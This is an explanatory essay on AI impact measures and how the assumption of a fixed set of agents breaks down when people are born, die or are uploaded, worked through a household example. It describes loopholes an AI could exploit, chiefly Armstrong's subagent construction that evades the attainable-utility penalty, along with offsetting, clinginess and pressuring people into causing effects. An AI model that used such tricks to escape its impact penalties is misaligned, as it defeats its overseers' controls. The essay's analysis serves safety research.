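# Impact measures that assume a fixed set of agents, and what breaks when people are born, die, are uploaded or are modified

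## What impact measures are and where they assume a fixed set of agents

An impact measure quantifies how much an artificial intelligence (AI) system changes the world or what people are able to do. Designers usually subtract it from the system's task reward, so that if two plans complete the task equally well, the one with less impact scores higher. AI safety researchers have been proposing such measures since about 2017 as one way to avoid side effects, which are changes the task did not call for.

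Some impact measures contain a model of the people around the AI. The model lists these agents and everything each of them can do and notice. The designer draws up the list before the AI acts, and it doesn't change afterward. But people are born and die, brain surgery can alter what they do and perceive, and uploading, which is still hypothetical, would run a person's mind as a computer program. If the AI helps cause such an event, the measure should give a sensible number for it, but a model with a fixed list may give a nonsensical number or none at all.

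### Why penalise impact

The standard example of a side effect involves a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in its path. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, explained on the podcast AXRP that breaking the vase is a side effect because the robot could have gone round it. A reward for reaching the far wall quickly includes no penalty for breaking the vase. The programmer could add a clause about vases, but would also need clauses for the cat, the carpet and whatever is in the next room.

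*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the reward into a part for the task and a part for everything else. Designers can foresee most of what matters to the task because they build the system for it. The other part would have to cover anything that might go wrong anywhere, and a penalty on large changes is a crude substitute for it. If the penalty works, it does so because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to hurt than help.

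*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews the more ambitious hope that "change little" might be easier to teach a powerful AI than the full range of human values, and would still rule out catastrophes, since a catastrophe is a large change. Krakovna holds a version of this view but doubts that a measure can be useful without any information about what people value. Every action rearranges a great many atoms, so somebody has to decide which rearrangements count, and deciding who belongs on the list of people is the same kind of choice.

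For agents built on language models, concern about side effects has mostly come up in testing. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites ToolEmu, which uses a language model to imitate real tools so that testers can find risky actions without causing damage. An impact measure instead penalizes side effects while the AI is choosing what to do.

### Baseline, deviation and weight

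Most proposals fit a single formula, which Lindner and colleagues write as

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \, d(s_t, b_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, and $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designer wrote down. The baseline $b_t$ is the state we compare $s_t$ with, the deviation $d$ measures how far apart they are, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty relative to the task.

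The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the AI was switched on. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses a small grid world to show the problem with this baseline. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer. Once he eats it, the starting state cannot be restored, so an AI penalized for every irreversible departure from that state has a reason to take the dish off the belt. Krakovna later pointed out on AXRP that the simplest reversibility penalty does not produce this behaviour in the sushi grid, because the robot cannot get back to the starting state whatever it does. The incentive still exists in any world where other people also change things.

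The inaction baseline removes this fault. It compares the world with how it would have been if the AI had done nothing from the start, and the customer eats his sushi in that world too. But this baseline introduces another fault. Suppose the AI earns its reward by lifting a vase off a moving belt before the vase breaks. In the inaction world the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, which the AI can undo by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. This behavior is known as offsetting.

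To avoid it, Alexander Turner and co-authors proposed the stepwise inaction baseline, which resets at every step and compares the AI's next action with doing nothing from that step on. The measure then penalizes each change once, when the AI makes it. Comparing only the immediate results would miss delayed effects, such as a vase breaking some time after the AI sets it on a moving belt. Krakovna and colleagues therefore project what follows from the action and from doing nothing, with the AI idle afterward in both cases, and compare the later outcomes.

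If an AI driving a car on a motorway does nothing, the car will crash, as Lindner and colleagues note. A penalty for departing from that baseline is of little use. Choosing a baseline also doesn't imply that it is good. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), the side-effects literature treats the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not a value against which to judge performance.

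The deviation needs to distinguish small losses from large ones. A test of whether the AI can get back to the baseline state cannot do this, because breaking one vase rules out a return just as breaking a hundred does. The weight determines which changes are worth making for the task. A robot cook should break eggs to make an omelette, but a robot crossing the room should leave the vase alone. Suppose a shortcut through the vase saves time worth 2 points, an omelette earns 20, and each breakage produces a deviation of 0.5 from the baseline in which the robot stands still. Any weight between 4 and 40 then gives the right behaviour. At a weight of 10, each breakage subtracts 5 points, which is more than the shortcut is worth but less than the omelette.

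### The stochastic game

None of this yet mentions people, except as a customer who eats. To bring them in, most authors use a stochastic game, the standard model of several agents acting in one changing world. It consists of

- an agent list $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$, which here includes the AI;
- a set $S$ of states of the world;
- for each agent $i$ an action set $A_i(s)$, containing everything that $i$ can do in state $s$;
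- a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$, which gives the probability of each next state $s'$ when the agents choose the actions $a_1$ to $a_n$.

(A game form is a game without payoffs for the agents.) Perceptions and policies also matter for modelling people. Each agent has a perception set $O_i$, the inputs it can tell apart, and a rule that determines which input it receives in each state. Its policy $\pi_i$ is the rule it uses to choose an action, possibly with some randomness, based on what it has perceived so far.

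In each round, the world is in some state, every agent perceives something, and every policy yields an action. The transition rule then takes all the actions together and produces the next state. The state can change between rounds in any way the designer has provided for, but the list of agents stays fixed. The set $N$ doesn't depend on the state $s$ or the time $t$, and the transition rule has exactly $n$ places for actions, each of which needs an entry in every round. A formula that sums over "all agents" implicitly uses the same $n$.

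### Three ways of treating other people

Many of the best-known measures leave other people out of the list altogether and look only at the AI's own options. Relative reachability is one. For two states $x$ and $y$, let $R(x; y)$ be the ease with which the AI can get from $x$ to $y$: it is 1 if the AI is already there, smaller the more steps the journey takes, and 0 if there is no way. The deviation of the actual state $s_t$ from the baseline state $s'_t$ is the average loss of this quantity over all states:

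$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

Breaking a vase makes every state in which the vase is intact unreachable, and breaking a hundred vases makes many more states unreachable. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a closely related measure that uses a set of auxiliary reward functions instead of states. It averages how much the AI's ability to do well on each of them changes, up or down. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports experiments in which even randomly generated auxiliary rewards made the AI behave conservatively while still doing its task.

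Naiff and Goel call such measures "indexical" because they define impact by what this particular agent can attain. The underlying model is a stochastic game with a single player, so the customer in the sushi restaurant has no action set. His appetite is part of the transition rule, like the conveyor belt's motor. Using the AI's options as a stand-in for everyone's is convenient and often works, because a broken vase is lost to people as well. It works less well where abilities differ. If a tall robot moves an old woman's pills to a top shelf, she can no longer reach them, even though the robot's own options have barely changed.

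Other measures count effects and subtract those due to other people. Let $E(\pi, \sigma)$ be the set of effects that follow if the AI carries out policy $\pi$ and the people carry out $\sigma$. The AI then pays for

$$E(\pi_{\text{AI}}, \pi_{\text{people}}) \setminus E(\varnothing, \pi_{\text{people}}),$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing and the backslash removes from the set on its left whatever also occurs in the set on its right. In both terms the people act as they would after watching the AI carry out its plan. If the noise of the vacuum cleaner drives somebody out of the room and he slams the door and cracks the glass, the crack turns up on both sides and the AI owes nothing for it. When the AI's earlier moves change which actions are open to the people later on, the sum has to run step by step, but the principle is the same. Its purpose is to cure clinginess, the tendency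 of an AI that pays for all change to stop people from changing things. The subtraction presupposes that the designer can identify every agent whose effects are to go uncharged. An effect produced by somebody who is not on the list, such as an agent that the AI itself has built, has no obvious owner.

The remaining measures score what other people can do. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, study an assistant that serves one person, the user, while another person, the bystander, happens to be in the same place. They measure a person's influence by the mutual information between that person's next few actions and the state that results, or roughly, how much the person's choices reveal about where the world will end up. Adding this up over an episode, with later moments discounted, gives a score $J_B$ for the bystander. The harm done by an assistant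 with policy $\pi_A$ is the drop in that score against a reference policy, such as one that picks actions at random:

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_A^{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A).$$

The reference policy serves as the baseline. In grid worlds where the assistant could move boxes, Yang and colleagues found a positive $D_B$ in 27% to 96% of randomly generated layouts, depending on the assistant's goal and abilities. Reachability can miss such losses because a place may remain accessible in principle while the assistant, rather than the bystander, now determines whether the bystander gets there.

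Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that relative reachability and AUP both take the AI's point of view. They compute each person's power (how many different goals the person could attain, and how reliably) and combine the results into a single number for the whole population, which the AI tries to raise. This is an objective rather than a penalty, but the number serves as an impact measure once someone compares it with a baseline. Heitzig and Potham also mention using it as a constraint, by requiring that it not fall below its starting value.

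*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) partly avoids the need for a fixed list of agents. It proposes rewarding an AI for the prospects it leaves to others when it has finished. These prospects are represented by a set of value functions, each of which assigns to every state the return that somebody could expect from there on. Each function is weighted by its probability. The general version does not require a set number of agents, because each function may belong to a different person, or all of them may be guesses about the same one. However, the weighted average does not record whose prospects rose and whose fell, and the probabilities are fixed in advance, so the AI's actions cannot change them. The versions that treat people differently or look after the worst-off person number the agents from 1 to $n$, so they again assume a fixed list.

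### The fixed-agent assumption

"A fixed set of agents" runs together three claims that can fail separately.

1. Fixed number: the same agents exist in every state, and on both sides of the comparison with the baseline.
2. Fixed action sets: what each agent can do never changes.
3. Fixed perception sets: what each agent can tell apart never changes.

The second claim is the easiest to drop, and many models have long omitted it. Replacing $A_i$ with $A_i(s)$ lets the available actions depend on the state. For example, if the state records that a person has a broken leg, climbing the stairs is not in that person's action set. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) and the later paper by Heitzig and Potham both allow this. The earlier paper also uses state-dependent action sets for the AI. When the AI binds itself by a promise,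 the actions that would break the promise are removed from its action set, which makes it easier for people to plan around the AI.

Perception sets, the inputs a person could receive, get less attention. In models that give people limited information, the state usually determines which input a person receives, but the set of possible inputs stays the same. Losing one's sight or gaining a new sense changes that set, whereas a locked door only changes which input the person receives. A policy maps inputs to actions, so it doesn't specify an action for an input that didn't exist when the designer wrote it. Yang and colleagues also explicitly hold the user's and bystander's policies fixed, which lets them attribute any difference in the bystander's score to the assistant.

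The assumption that the number of agents is fixed is the hard one to remove. In both of Heitzig and Potham's papers, the action sets depend on the state $s$ but the set of humans does not. Near the end of the later paper, Heitzig and Potham note that in very large settings, problems of population ethics and of who counts as human are likely to arise, much as they do in welfare theory. But the size of the setting seems irrelevant, since a single birth in one household is enough to raise such problems. A designer could keep the set constant by including a slot for everyone who might ever exist, but would then have to decide what an empty slot contributes to the total.

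How much the assumption matters depends on the measure. It causes almost no mathematical difficulty for relative reachability and AUP, because the only agent they include is the AI, which still exists after a person dies. The penalty for a death is well defined as the loss of all the states in which that person is alive, computed in the same way as the loss of the states in which a vase is intact. A measure that subtracts other people's effects requires a policy for each of them, and therefore a list of who they are. The problem is worst for a measure that adds up people's options, because the sum itself is taken over a fixed list of people.

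### A household with four possible events

In this example, Ann and Ben live with an AI assistant that keeps their calendar, drives the car, sorts Ben's heart pills and pays the bills. The agent list is Ann, Ben and the AI. Four things may happen, each starting from this household, so Ben's death and his upload are alternatives.

| Event | Agent list afterwards | What else changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
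| A child, Cara, is born | Ann, Ben, Cara, the AI | Cara's action and perception sets start small and grow |
| Ben dies | Ann, the AI | Nothing need change for Ann except her circumstances |
| Ann has brain surgery | Ann, Ben, the AI | Ann's action set, her perception set and perhaps her policy |
| Ben is uploaded | Open: it depends on whether the program is Ben, and on whether his body lives on | The program's actions and inputs are those of a computer |

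The assistant can contribute to any of these events. It may have booked the fertility clinic, let the heart pills run out, found the surgeon or paid for the brain scan. An impact measure therefore has to compare what happened with a baseline in which the assistant did nothing and the event may never have happened.

The formula of Yang and colleagues uses two scores for each member of the household, one under the assistant's actual conduct and one under the baseline. Cara has no baseline score, because she does not exist in the baseline. After his death, Ben has only a baseline score. The missing score could be set to zero, but a living person whose choices make no difference to anything also scores zero, and whether the two cases should count alike is not a question of arithmetic. Ann has both scores, but they refer to different sets of actions and perceptions, and so to different ranges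 of things she could have done. For Ben after the upload, somebody must first decide which agent's score to put into the formula.

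## Who answers for what a new agent does

Suppose an AI finds a cure for a fatal disease and is penalized for every difference between the actual world and one in which it did nothing. The cured patients go on to drive cars, build sheds and break plates, none of which they do in the comparison world. The AI therefore gets the smallest penalty by curing the patients and keeping them unconscious, or by keeping the cure secret, which is an extreme form of clinginess.

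The stepwise inaction baseline removes part of the problem. Once the AI has released the cure, the patients' later behavior is part of both outcomes in every further comparison, so restraining them doesn't reduce the measured impact. But while the AI is still deciding whether to release the cure, the projected consequences include everyone's reactions, so it will still prefer plans that people hardly react to.

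An AI penalized for what people do has a reason to stop them from changing things, a problem called clinginess. Removing that penalty gives the AI a reason to work through people instead. An assistant that would be penalized for breaking a vase can talk Ben into breaking it, or threaten him until he does. The designer would like to penalize the AI if Ben breaks the vase at gunpoint, but not if he breaks it because he disliked something the AI said. It is hard to see how to separate the two cases without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable. Alexander Turner described this trade-off in 2018 and suspected that it might be fundamental, although he had a scheme that deals with clinginess fairly well.

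### Turner's scheme

The scheme uses a stochastic game in which one player is the AI and the other stands for all the people. Doing nothing is always allowed. The scheme assumes that the AI can perfectly predict the results of any combination of behavior, including combinations that never occur, and that it can identify every relevant agent. Turner thought this last condition was difficult to meet robustly but saw no way to avoid it.

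In the simplest case, the AI makes one choice and the game ends. For example, one button might raze a city for a tiny gain and another might do nothing. The impact measure penalizes the AI for any effect of its choice that would not have happened if it had done nothing, however long the effect takes to appear. Nobody gets a chance to respond, so the effects of the AI's choice don't need to be separated from the effects of later choices.

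In a repeated game, people do respond to the AI. In Turner's formula for this case, people in both worlds act as though they had watched the AI carry out its plan, so the subtraction doesn't count the slammed door against the AI. This works as long as the AI's moves never change what people are able to do.

An AI's actions usually change the effect of another agent's decision. Suppose the AI pushes a vase to within Ben's reach and Ben decides to break it. In the comparison world, Ben makes the same swing, but the vase is out of reach. It breaks only in the actual world, so the impact measure still penalizes the AI for Ben's decision.

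Turner's answer is to make the comparison separately for every step of the plan. Let $\pi^{:t}$ mean "follow $\pi$ for the first $t$ steps, then do nothing". One way to write the set of effects charged to the AI over $T$ steps is

$$E(\pi_{\text{AI}}, \pi_{\text{people}}) \cap \bigcup_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ E(\pi_{\text{AI}}^{:t}, \pi_{\text{people}}^{:t}) \setminus E(\pi_{\text{AI}}^{:t-1}, \pi_{\text{people}}^{:t}) \Big].$$

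The bracket compares two simulations that differ only in whether the AI makes its move at step $t$. Both run long enough to include delayed effects. When $t$ is the step of the push, Ben's later swing occurs in neither simulation. When $t$ is the step at which he swings, the vase is within his reach in both. Neither comparison therefore counts the breakage, and the AI is penalized only for moving the vase.

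The rule uses the intersection on the left because interrupting a plan can cause harm that completing it would prevent. If the AI knocks a vase off a table and catches it a moment later, the simulation that stops after the knock contains a broken vase. The rule should not penalize the AI for that, so it keeps only effects that also happen, at the same time and in the same way, when the AI carries out the whole plan. The number of simulations grows with the number of steps, not the number of people.

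### Cara's birth and Ben's death

Turner did not apply the scheme to births and deaths, so the results for the household of Ann, Ben and their assistant are derived here from his formulas.

Suppose a fertility clinic is ready to treat Ann and is waiting only for payment, which the assistant makes. Under the formula for the repeated game, the assistant doesn't pay in the comparison world. Ann and Ben don't pay either, even if they would have paid had the assistant not done so, because the formula makes them act as though they had seen it pay. Cara is therefore never conceived in that world. Everything she does occurs only in the actual world, so under this formula the assistant is responsible for all of it, including drawing on the wall in crayon, taking exams and building a house at forty.

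If Ann and Ben instead have Cara without the assistant's help, she exists in both the actual world and the comparison world, and most of what she does cancels out. But she isn't on the agent list, so the model treats her as part of the surroundings, like the weather. The assistant isn't penalized if the noise of the vacuum cleaner drives Ben out of the room and he slams the door. It is penalized if Cara does the same, because nothing in the formula makes her act in the comparison world as though she had heard the noise.

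The step-by-step rule charges the assistant for Cara's life at the step where the assistant pays the clinic. In both simulations for that step, Ann and Ben do nothing afterward, but Cara carries on because she has no policy for the rule to cut short. Her simulated childhood, with motionless parents, will not be much like her real one. Since the rule charges only for exact matches, which of her deeds the assistant is charged for depends partly on accidents of the simulation.

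Clinginess also returns. The clause that exempts the assistant from a penalty for a vase it catches also exempts it for anything Cara would have done if it had not stopped her. The assistant is penalized for keeping her in a playpen, but that is only one effect, and it may remove thousands of others from the penalty.

Now suppose the AI assistant puts the wrong pills in Ben's box and he dies. His death happens in the actual world but not in the comparison world, so it is penalized as one effect. Everything Ben would have done with the rest of his life happens only in the comparison world, and the backslash discards effects of that kind, so the AI gets no penalty for them. If each effect carries a penalty of 0.01 points and Cara's life contains 50,000 effects, the penalty is 500 points for helping with her birth and 0.01 points for killing Ben, plus the penalty for any further effects of his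 death, such as those of the funeral.

A designer could give death a very large weight, but this would build in the kind of value judgment that an impact measure was meant to avoid. Penalizing the AI for missing effects as well as extra ones would count Ben's lost years against it. But it would also penalize the AI for preventing accidents, which would encourage offsetting, such as putting the vase back on the belt.

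Ben's death also leaves part of the repeated-game formula undefined. In the comparison world he is alive and is supposed to act as he would after watching the AI's plan, but in that plan he dies. No policy describes what he does after watching himself die, so the designer can choose any behavior for him. That choice can only remove effects from those attributed to the AI, because it enters the part of the formula that is subtracted.

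The step-by-step rule doesn't specify which new agents deserve a place on the list. Suppose Cara is given one in advance. If we can tell who is who in the two worlds, the rule would treat her choices after birth like Ben's and not penalize the assistant for them, which is sensible for a child. But suppose the assistant builds a machine. If the machine also gets a place, the assistant can have it do whatever the assistant would have been penalized for doing. If it doesn't get one, the assistant is penalized for all the machine's effects and has little reason to build it, although it could still persuade Ben to build one.

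### Measures without an agent list

Assistants built on language models now routinely start further agents to handle parts of a task. It would therefore be convenient to have a measure that didn't need to know who the agents are. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) seems to be one, since it looks only at the AI's own prospects. With the stepwise inaction baseline, its penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

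$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \big|.$$

Here $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the most auxiliary reward $R_i$ the AI can expect to collect if it takes action $a$ now and then pursues only $R_i$. The assistant is penalized for Cara's birth only if her birth changes these expected amounts. After that, she exists on both sides of every comparison, so the assistant is no longer penalized for what she does during her life. Unfortunately, this also removes the penalty for what is done by agents that the AI builds to do its work.

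Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) shows this with robots on a grid. A robot can assemble a second robot, which he calls a subagent, from nearby parts. The single auxiliary goal is to get a robot onto a red button. The first robot programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then to obey the first robot. Throughout the assembly, the first robot's best way to get the button pressed is to walk there itself, and a subagent that stands still for two turns can neither help nor hinder it. The first robot is therefore equally able to get the button pressed whether it continues building or pauses, so the penalty is zero at every step.

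Once the subagent is running, the first robot does nothing for the rest of the episode, so its action $a$ is $\varnothing$. With this baseline, the two terms of the penalty are then identical and cancel, and the robot incurs no penalty whatever the subagent does.

Projecting further ahead, as Krakovna and colleagues do, closes part of this gap. If the first robot does nothing both in the projection and in reality, the subagent cannot tell the two apart, so it cannot behave well only in the projection. The comparison therefore includes what the subagent actually does. From the moment the subagent is created, the measure works much like one with the plain inaction baseline.

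That baseline has a loophole too. In another of Armstrong's grids, the robot starts 8 moves from the red button and is penalized if its ability to get the button pressed rises above the starting level, so it must not go any closer. Its task is to get a robot onto a blue button. The short corridor passes near the red button, so the robot has to take a winding route of 28 moves, but a subagent it builds can take the corridor in 9. Beside the red button, the subagent could press it in one move, but the penalty depends on how soon the *first* robot could get it pressed, which is still 8 moves. If each turn's delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth, the task is worth about 0.05 by the winding route and 0.39 by the corridor, before counting the delay from building the subagent, so building is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 turns.

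The trick works only if the first robot gives up control of the subagent. If the subagent obeyed shouted orders, the first robot could have the red button pressed at once, and its measured ability would jump. The measure therefore penalizes the robot less for releasing an agent that takes no orders than for releasing one that does, which is the reverse of what most people would want. The measure is better at preventing losses of ability. A robot that gives its only legs to an independent subagent can no longer reach the button, so the measure penalizes it. Armstrong concludes that subagents let an AI become stronger than such a measure is meant to allow, but not weaker.

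The designer could add the subagent's abilities to the penalty, but that requires a way to recognize a subagent. Instead of building a robot, the AI might set a boulder rolling down the corridor towards the blue button. Asking what would happen if the boulder decided to turn makes no sense, and it makes little more sense for a robot hard-wired to go straight. One proposal avoids having to recognize subagents by including an auxiliary reward for being in any state except the one before the subagent existed, so that the measure always detects the subagent's creation. Armstrong, in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, replied that this still needs a general account of what a subagent is, a problem he suspects has no solution. That reply seems too strong, since the designer could single out the starting state without knowing anything about subagents. His other objection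 is harder to answer. A penalty for creating the subagent deters the AI only if it exceeds the penalty for doing the job itself, and a well-programmed subagent can keep the creation penalty small.

A complete list of agents would not fully repair AUP either. The penalty depends on what the AI could do in future, so the AI can lower it by limiting its own options. A robot that somehow stops itself from turning while it walks can take the short corridor past the red button without penalty, because it can no longer turn towards the button. Armstrong regards the subagent as a particularly clear case of this general fault. Turner later tried replacing the auxiliary goals with the AI's own task, so that the AI is penalised for becoming better at that task. This blocks many tricks, but doing nothing still carries no penalty, and an AI can time the construction of a subagent so that building it and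 doing nothing leave the AI with equal prospects.

Researchers still build on AUP. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses an extension of it as one of five components of an AI designed to accept correction and shutdown.

### Carl and the vase

A commenter on Armstrong's post attributed the loophole to the penalty treating humans and subagents alike. In the commenter's example, Alice and Bob have a son, Carl, who walks around and breaks a vase. Who is responsible depends on many things, including Carl's age, and people have developed intricate rules for settling such questions. The commenter was impressed by how well simple measures work in simple settings, but expected a robust measure to need a good deal of specific information about the real world.

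Turner disagreed in his reply. He thought there was already evidence that simple measures work in complex environments, and he called responsibility a red herring. In his view, impact depends on how an event changes someone's ability to get what they want, so breaking the vase affects its owner no matter who does it.

One way to apply the commenter's view is to penalize the AI for everything done by a child it helped bring into the world, with the penalty falling from the full amount at birth to zero at eighteen. The AI then incurs no penalty for Cara's house at forty, or for her exams if she takes them at eighteen or later. But it has a reason to limit what she does before she turns eighteen. The scale is also hard to apply to a program, which may be as capable in its first minute as it will ever be, so there is no obvious age at which it becomes responsible for its own actions. Adding more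 social detail makes the penalties look more reasonable in familiar cases, but the AI can still look for unfamiliar cases that the rule handles badly.

Turner's evidence about complex environments does not settle the matter, because a large world tests this loophole only if the AI in it can build other agents. His point about responsibility is stronger. Armstrong's robot shows that AUP measures the wrong abilities, not that it blames the wrong party, because what the first robot can achieve stays level while a subagent that nobody controls acts without restriction. If the subagent locked Ann out of her house, a measure of what *people* can still do would register the harm without anyone having to decide whose act it was. That measure would still have to compare the world with one in which the AI had not built the subagent, but the comparison is about what the AI caused, not who is to blame.

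Cara is a harder case for Turner than the subagent is. Her birth deprives Ann of sleep, free evenings and perhaps a promotion. If impact is loss of ability, regardless of who chose it, the assistant is penalized for helping Ann have the child she wanted. To remove that penalty, the designer has to say that the loss was Ann's own choice, which is a judgment about responsibility.

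## How births and deaths move a total over people

A measure of what people can still do requires the designer to combine several people's scores into one number, though it doesn't require deciding who caused a particular change, such as a broken vase. A birth adds a score to the list, and a death removes one unless the designer keeps the dead person on the list and picks a value for them. Heitzig and Potham worked out a measure of this kind in detail in 2025 and revised it in August 2026. The effect of births and deaths on their measure follows from simple arithmetic.

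### From one goal to a household

In this measure, a goal is a set of world states that somebody might want to bring about. Person $h$'s capability $C_h^g(s)$ to attain goal $g$ from state $s$ is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if the world has reached an end state without it. Otherwise, it is the expected capability in the next state, multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1. Apart from the discount, $C$ is the probability that the goal comes about while $h$ pursues it. The AI predicts how $h$ would behave, mistakes included, with each goal in a list $G_h$ of possible goals, rather than guessing what $h$ really wants. It could therefore also change the score by changing how people decide.

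A person's power combines these capabilities:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g \in G_h} C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1.$$

If Ann can bring about any one of four outcomes for certain, she has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. The exponent $\zeta$ gives less weight to unreliable goals. With $\zeta = 2$, four goals that each have a 50% chance give a sum of $4 \times \tfrac14 = 1$, or 0 bits, the same as one certain goal.

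The last step combines the people:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}, \qquad \xi > 0.$$

With $\xi = 1$, each person adds one divided by their effective number of attainable goals to the sum, so Ann, with four, adds 1/4. The sum measures powerlessness, and the minus sign makes $P$ fall when the sum grows. Taking one attainable goal from somebody who has a hundred raises the sum by about 0.0001, whereas taking one from somebody who has two raises it by 0.5.

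This steepness protects the least powerful. If Ben goes from two options to one, then with $\xi = 1$ no gain to one other person who starts with two options can make up for it, because that person's whole contribution to the tally is 0.5. With $\xi = 2$, even gains to three such people can't make up for it. Losses are easier to offset between people with many options. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham calculate that, for large $k$, two extra options for a person with $k$ options, or five for a person with $2k$, offset taking one option from someone else with $k$.

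In 2025 Heitzig and Potham chose these functions mostly for the incentives they would give an AI. The revision derives most of them from axioms. The axioms for $C$ leave two functions undetermined, and Heitzig and Potham say they take the simplest ones. The axioms for $I$ determine the form above. The power of $\zeta$ comes from a preference for reliable goals together with the requirement that delaying all goals equally leave rankings unchanged. The logarithm comes from the requirement that power in two unrelated situations add up. The derivation for $P$ is as follows.

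- P0 to P3: only the individual scores matter, and it doesn't matter whose they are. $P$ rises if any score rises. A person whose score is the same in two states has no influence on which of them ranks higher. For a population of a given size, $P$ must then be an increasing function of a sum with one term per person.
- P4: adding an "all powerful" person, whose score tends to infinity, leaves $P$ unchanged.
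- P5: discounting all capabilities alike, as a common delay would, doesn't change which of two states ranks higher. Each term must then be linear in the score, a growing exponential or a negative exponential.
- P6 or P7: under P6, moving power from a stronger to a weaker person raises $P$. Under P7, some losses to one person cannot be made up by any gain to one other person who was equally powerful. Either axiom leaves only the negative exponential.
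- P8: if there is only one person, power in unrelated situations adds up. This fixes the outer logarithm.

The 2025 version includes an experiment in a small grid world. In all five training runs, a robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the way of the person behind it. The experiment included only one person, so it supports how the measure scores an individual but doesn't test how it combines individuals' scores.

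### A birth, a death and the list

Heitzig and Potham work through no births or deaths. The figures for the household here apply their formula with $\xi = 1$.

Ann and Ben have 2 bits each, so the tally is 1/4 + 1/4 and $P = 1$. Now Cara is born. Suppose she has 3 bits, a high estimate for a baby, and her parents' scores stay the same. She adds 1/8 to the tally, and $P$ falls to 0.68. Her birth counts as a loss even though she has twice as many options as either parent. For $P$ to return to 1, Ann and Ben would each have to gain about 0.42 bits, going from four options to more than five, but new parents tend to report having fewer options.

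Suppose instead that Ben dies and the designer removes him from the list. His 1/4 drops out of the tally and $P$ rises to 2. Even if Ann lost half her own options because of his death, $P$ would be no lower than before. If Ann died too and the designer removed her, the tally would be 0 and $P$ would be infinite, so the measure would give its best possible score to a house with nobody in it.

A designer who dislikes this can keep Ben on the list at 0 bits after he dies. His term then rises from 1/4 to 1, and $P$ falls to −0.32. But consistency suggests also listing Cara at 0 bits before she is born, in which case her birth raises $P$ from −0.58 to 0.68. Changing only how the list is kept turns Cara's birth from a loss of 0.32 into a gain of 1.26, and Ben's death from a gain of 1 into a loss of 1.32.

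None of these conventions seems right on closer inspection. Listing the dead but not the unborn makes both births and deaths count as losses. Everyone who is born eventually dies and then adds 1 to the tally forever, so the AI has an even stronger reason to prevent births. Listing the unborn gives it a reason to bring every possible person on the list into existence. It also treats Cara as if she had gained 3 bits by being born. *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, a paper on well-being by the economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), argues that it makes no sense to say that somebody gains by coming into existence, because people who don't exist have no interests or preferences. A person who survives an illness does gain, but survival extends an existing life rather than adding a new one.

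### Scoring someone who cannot act

Scoring a dead person at zero bits is debatable. A score of zero means that the sum inside the logarithm is 1, as when exactly one goal is certain. If no goals were attainable, the score would be minus infinity, and it would pull $P$ down with it. Heitzig and Potham rule this out by requiring every state of the world to fulfill at least one goal on the list, so no score can fall below 0.

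The same requirement often gives a person who cannot act a score *above* 0, because goals can come about without them. Take a dead or comatose Ben whose listed goals are the present state and two end states, each of which will occur with probability 1/2 whatever he might have wanted. With $\zeta = 2$ and negligible discounting,

$$I_{\text{Ben}} = \log_2\left(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14\right) \approx 0.58 \text{ bits}.$$

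If Ben stays on the list at this score after his death, $P$ is 0.13 instead of −0.32.

Predictability makes the problem worse. If one end state were certain, Ben would score 1 bit. If three more states were certain to follow one another, and each counted as a goal, he would score $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, as much as a living person who can choose among four outcomes. This setup is plausible because an appendix to the revised paper suggests making every possible state a goal, so that the designer doesn't have to list goals by hand.

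This happens because $C$ measures how likely a goal is while the person pursues it, not how much difference the pursuit makes. The influence score of Yang and colleagues would be zero here, since nothing Ben does affects the result. A designer could subtract from $C$ the chance that the goal would come about anyway, but this would conflict with one of the axioms for $C$, which says that capability is zero only if the goal has no chance of coming about.

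### Total, average and minimum

The table compares $P$ with three simpler ways of combining the same scores.

| Household | Total | Average | Minimum | $P$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann and Ben, 2 bits each | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Cara born with 3 bits | 7 | 2.33 | 2 | 0.68 |
| Cara born with 1 bit | 5 | 1.67 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben dead and struck off | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben dead and kept at 0 bits | 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.32 |
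| Cara unborn but listed at 0 bits | 4 | 1.33 | 0 | −0.58 |

One clear advantage of the total is that a person at 0 bits adds nothing, so it makes no difference whether the dead and the unborn are on the list. But the total also gives the AI a reason to create more people, and this reason is very strong because bits are logarithmic. To add 10 bits by helping Ann, the AI would have to multiply her options by 1,024. Ten new people with two options each would also add 10 bits, and if people could be copied, the AI might be able to add them without any births.

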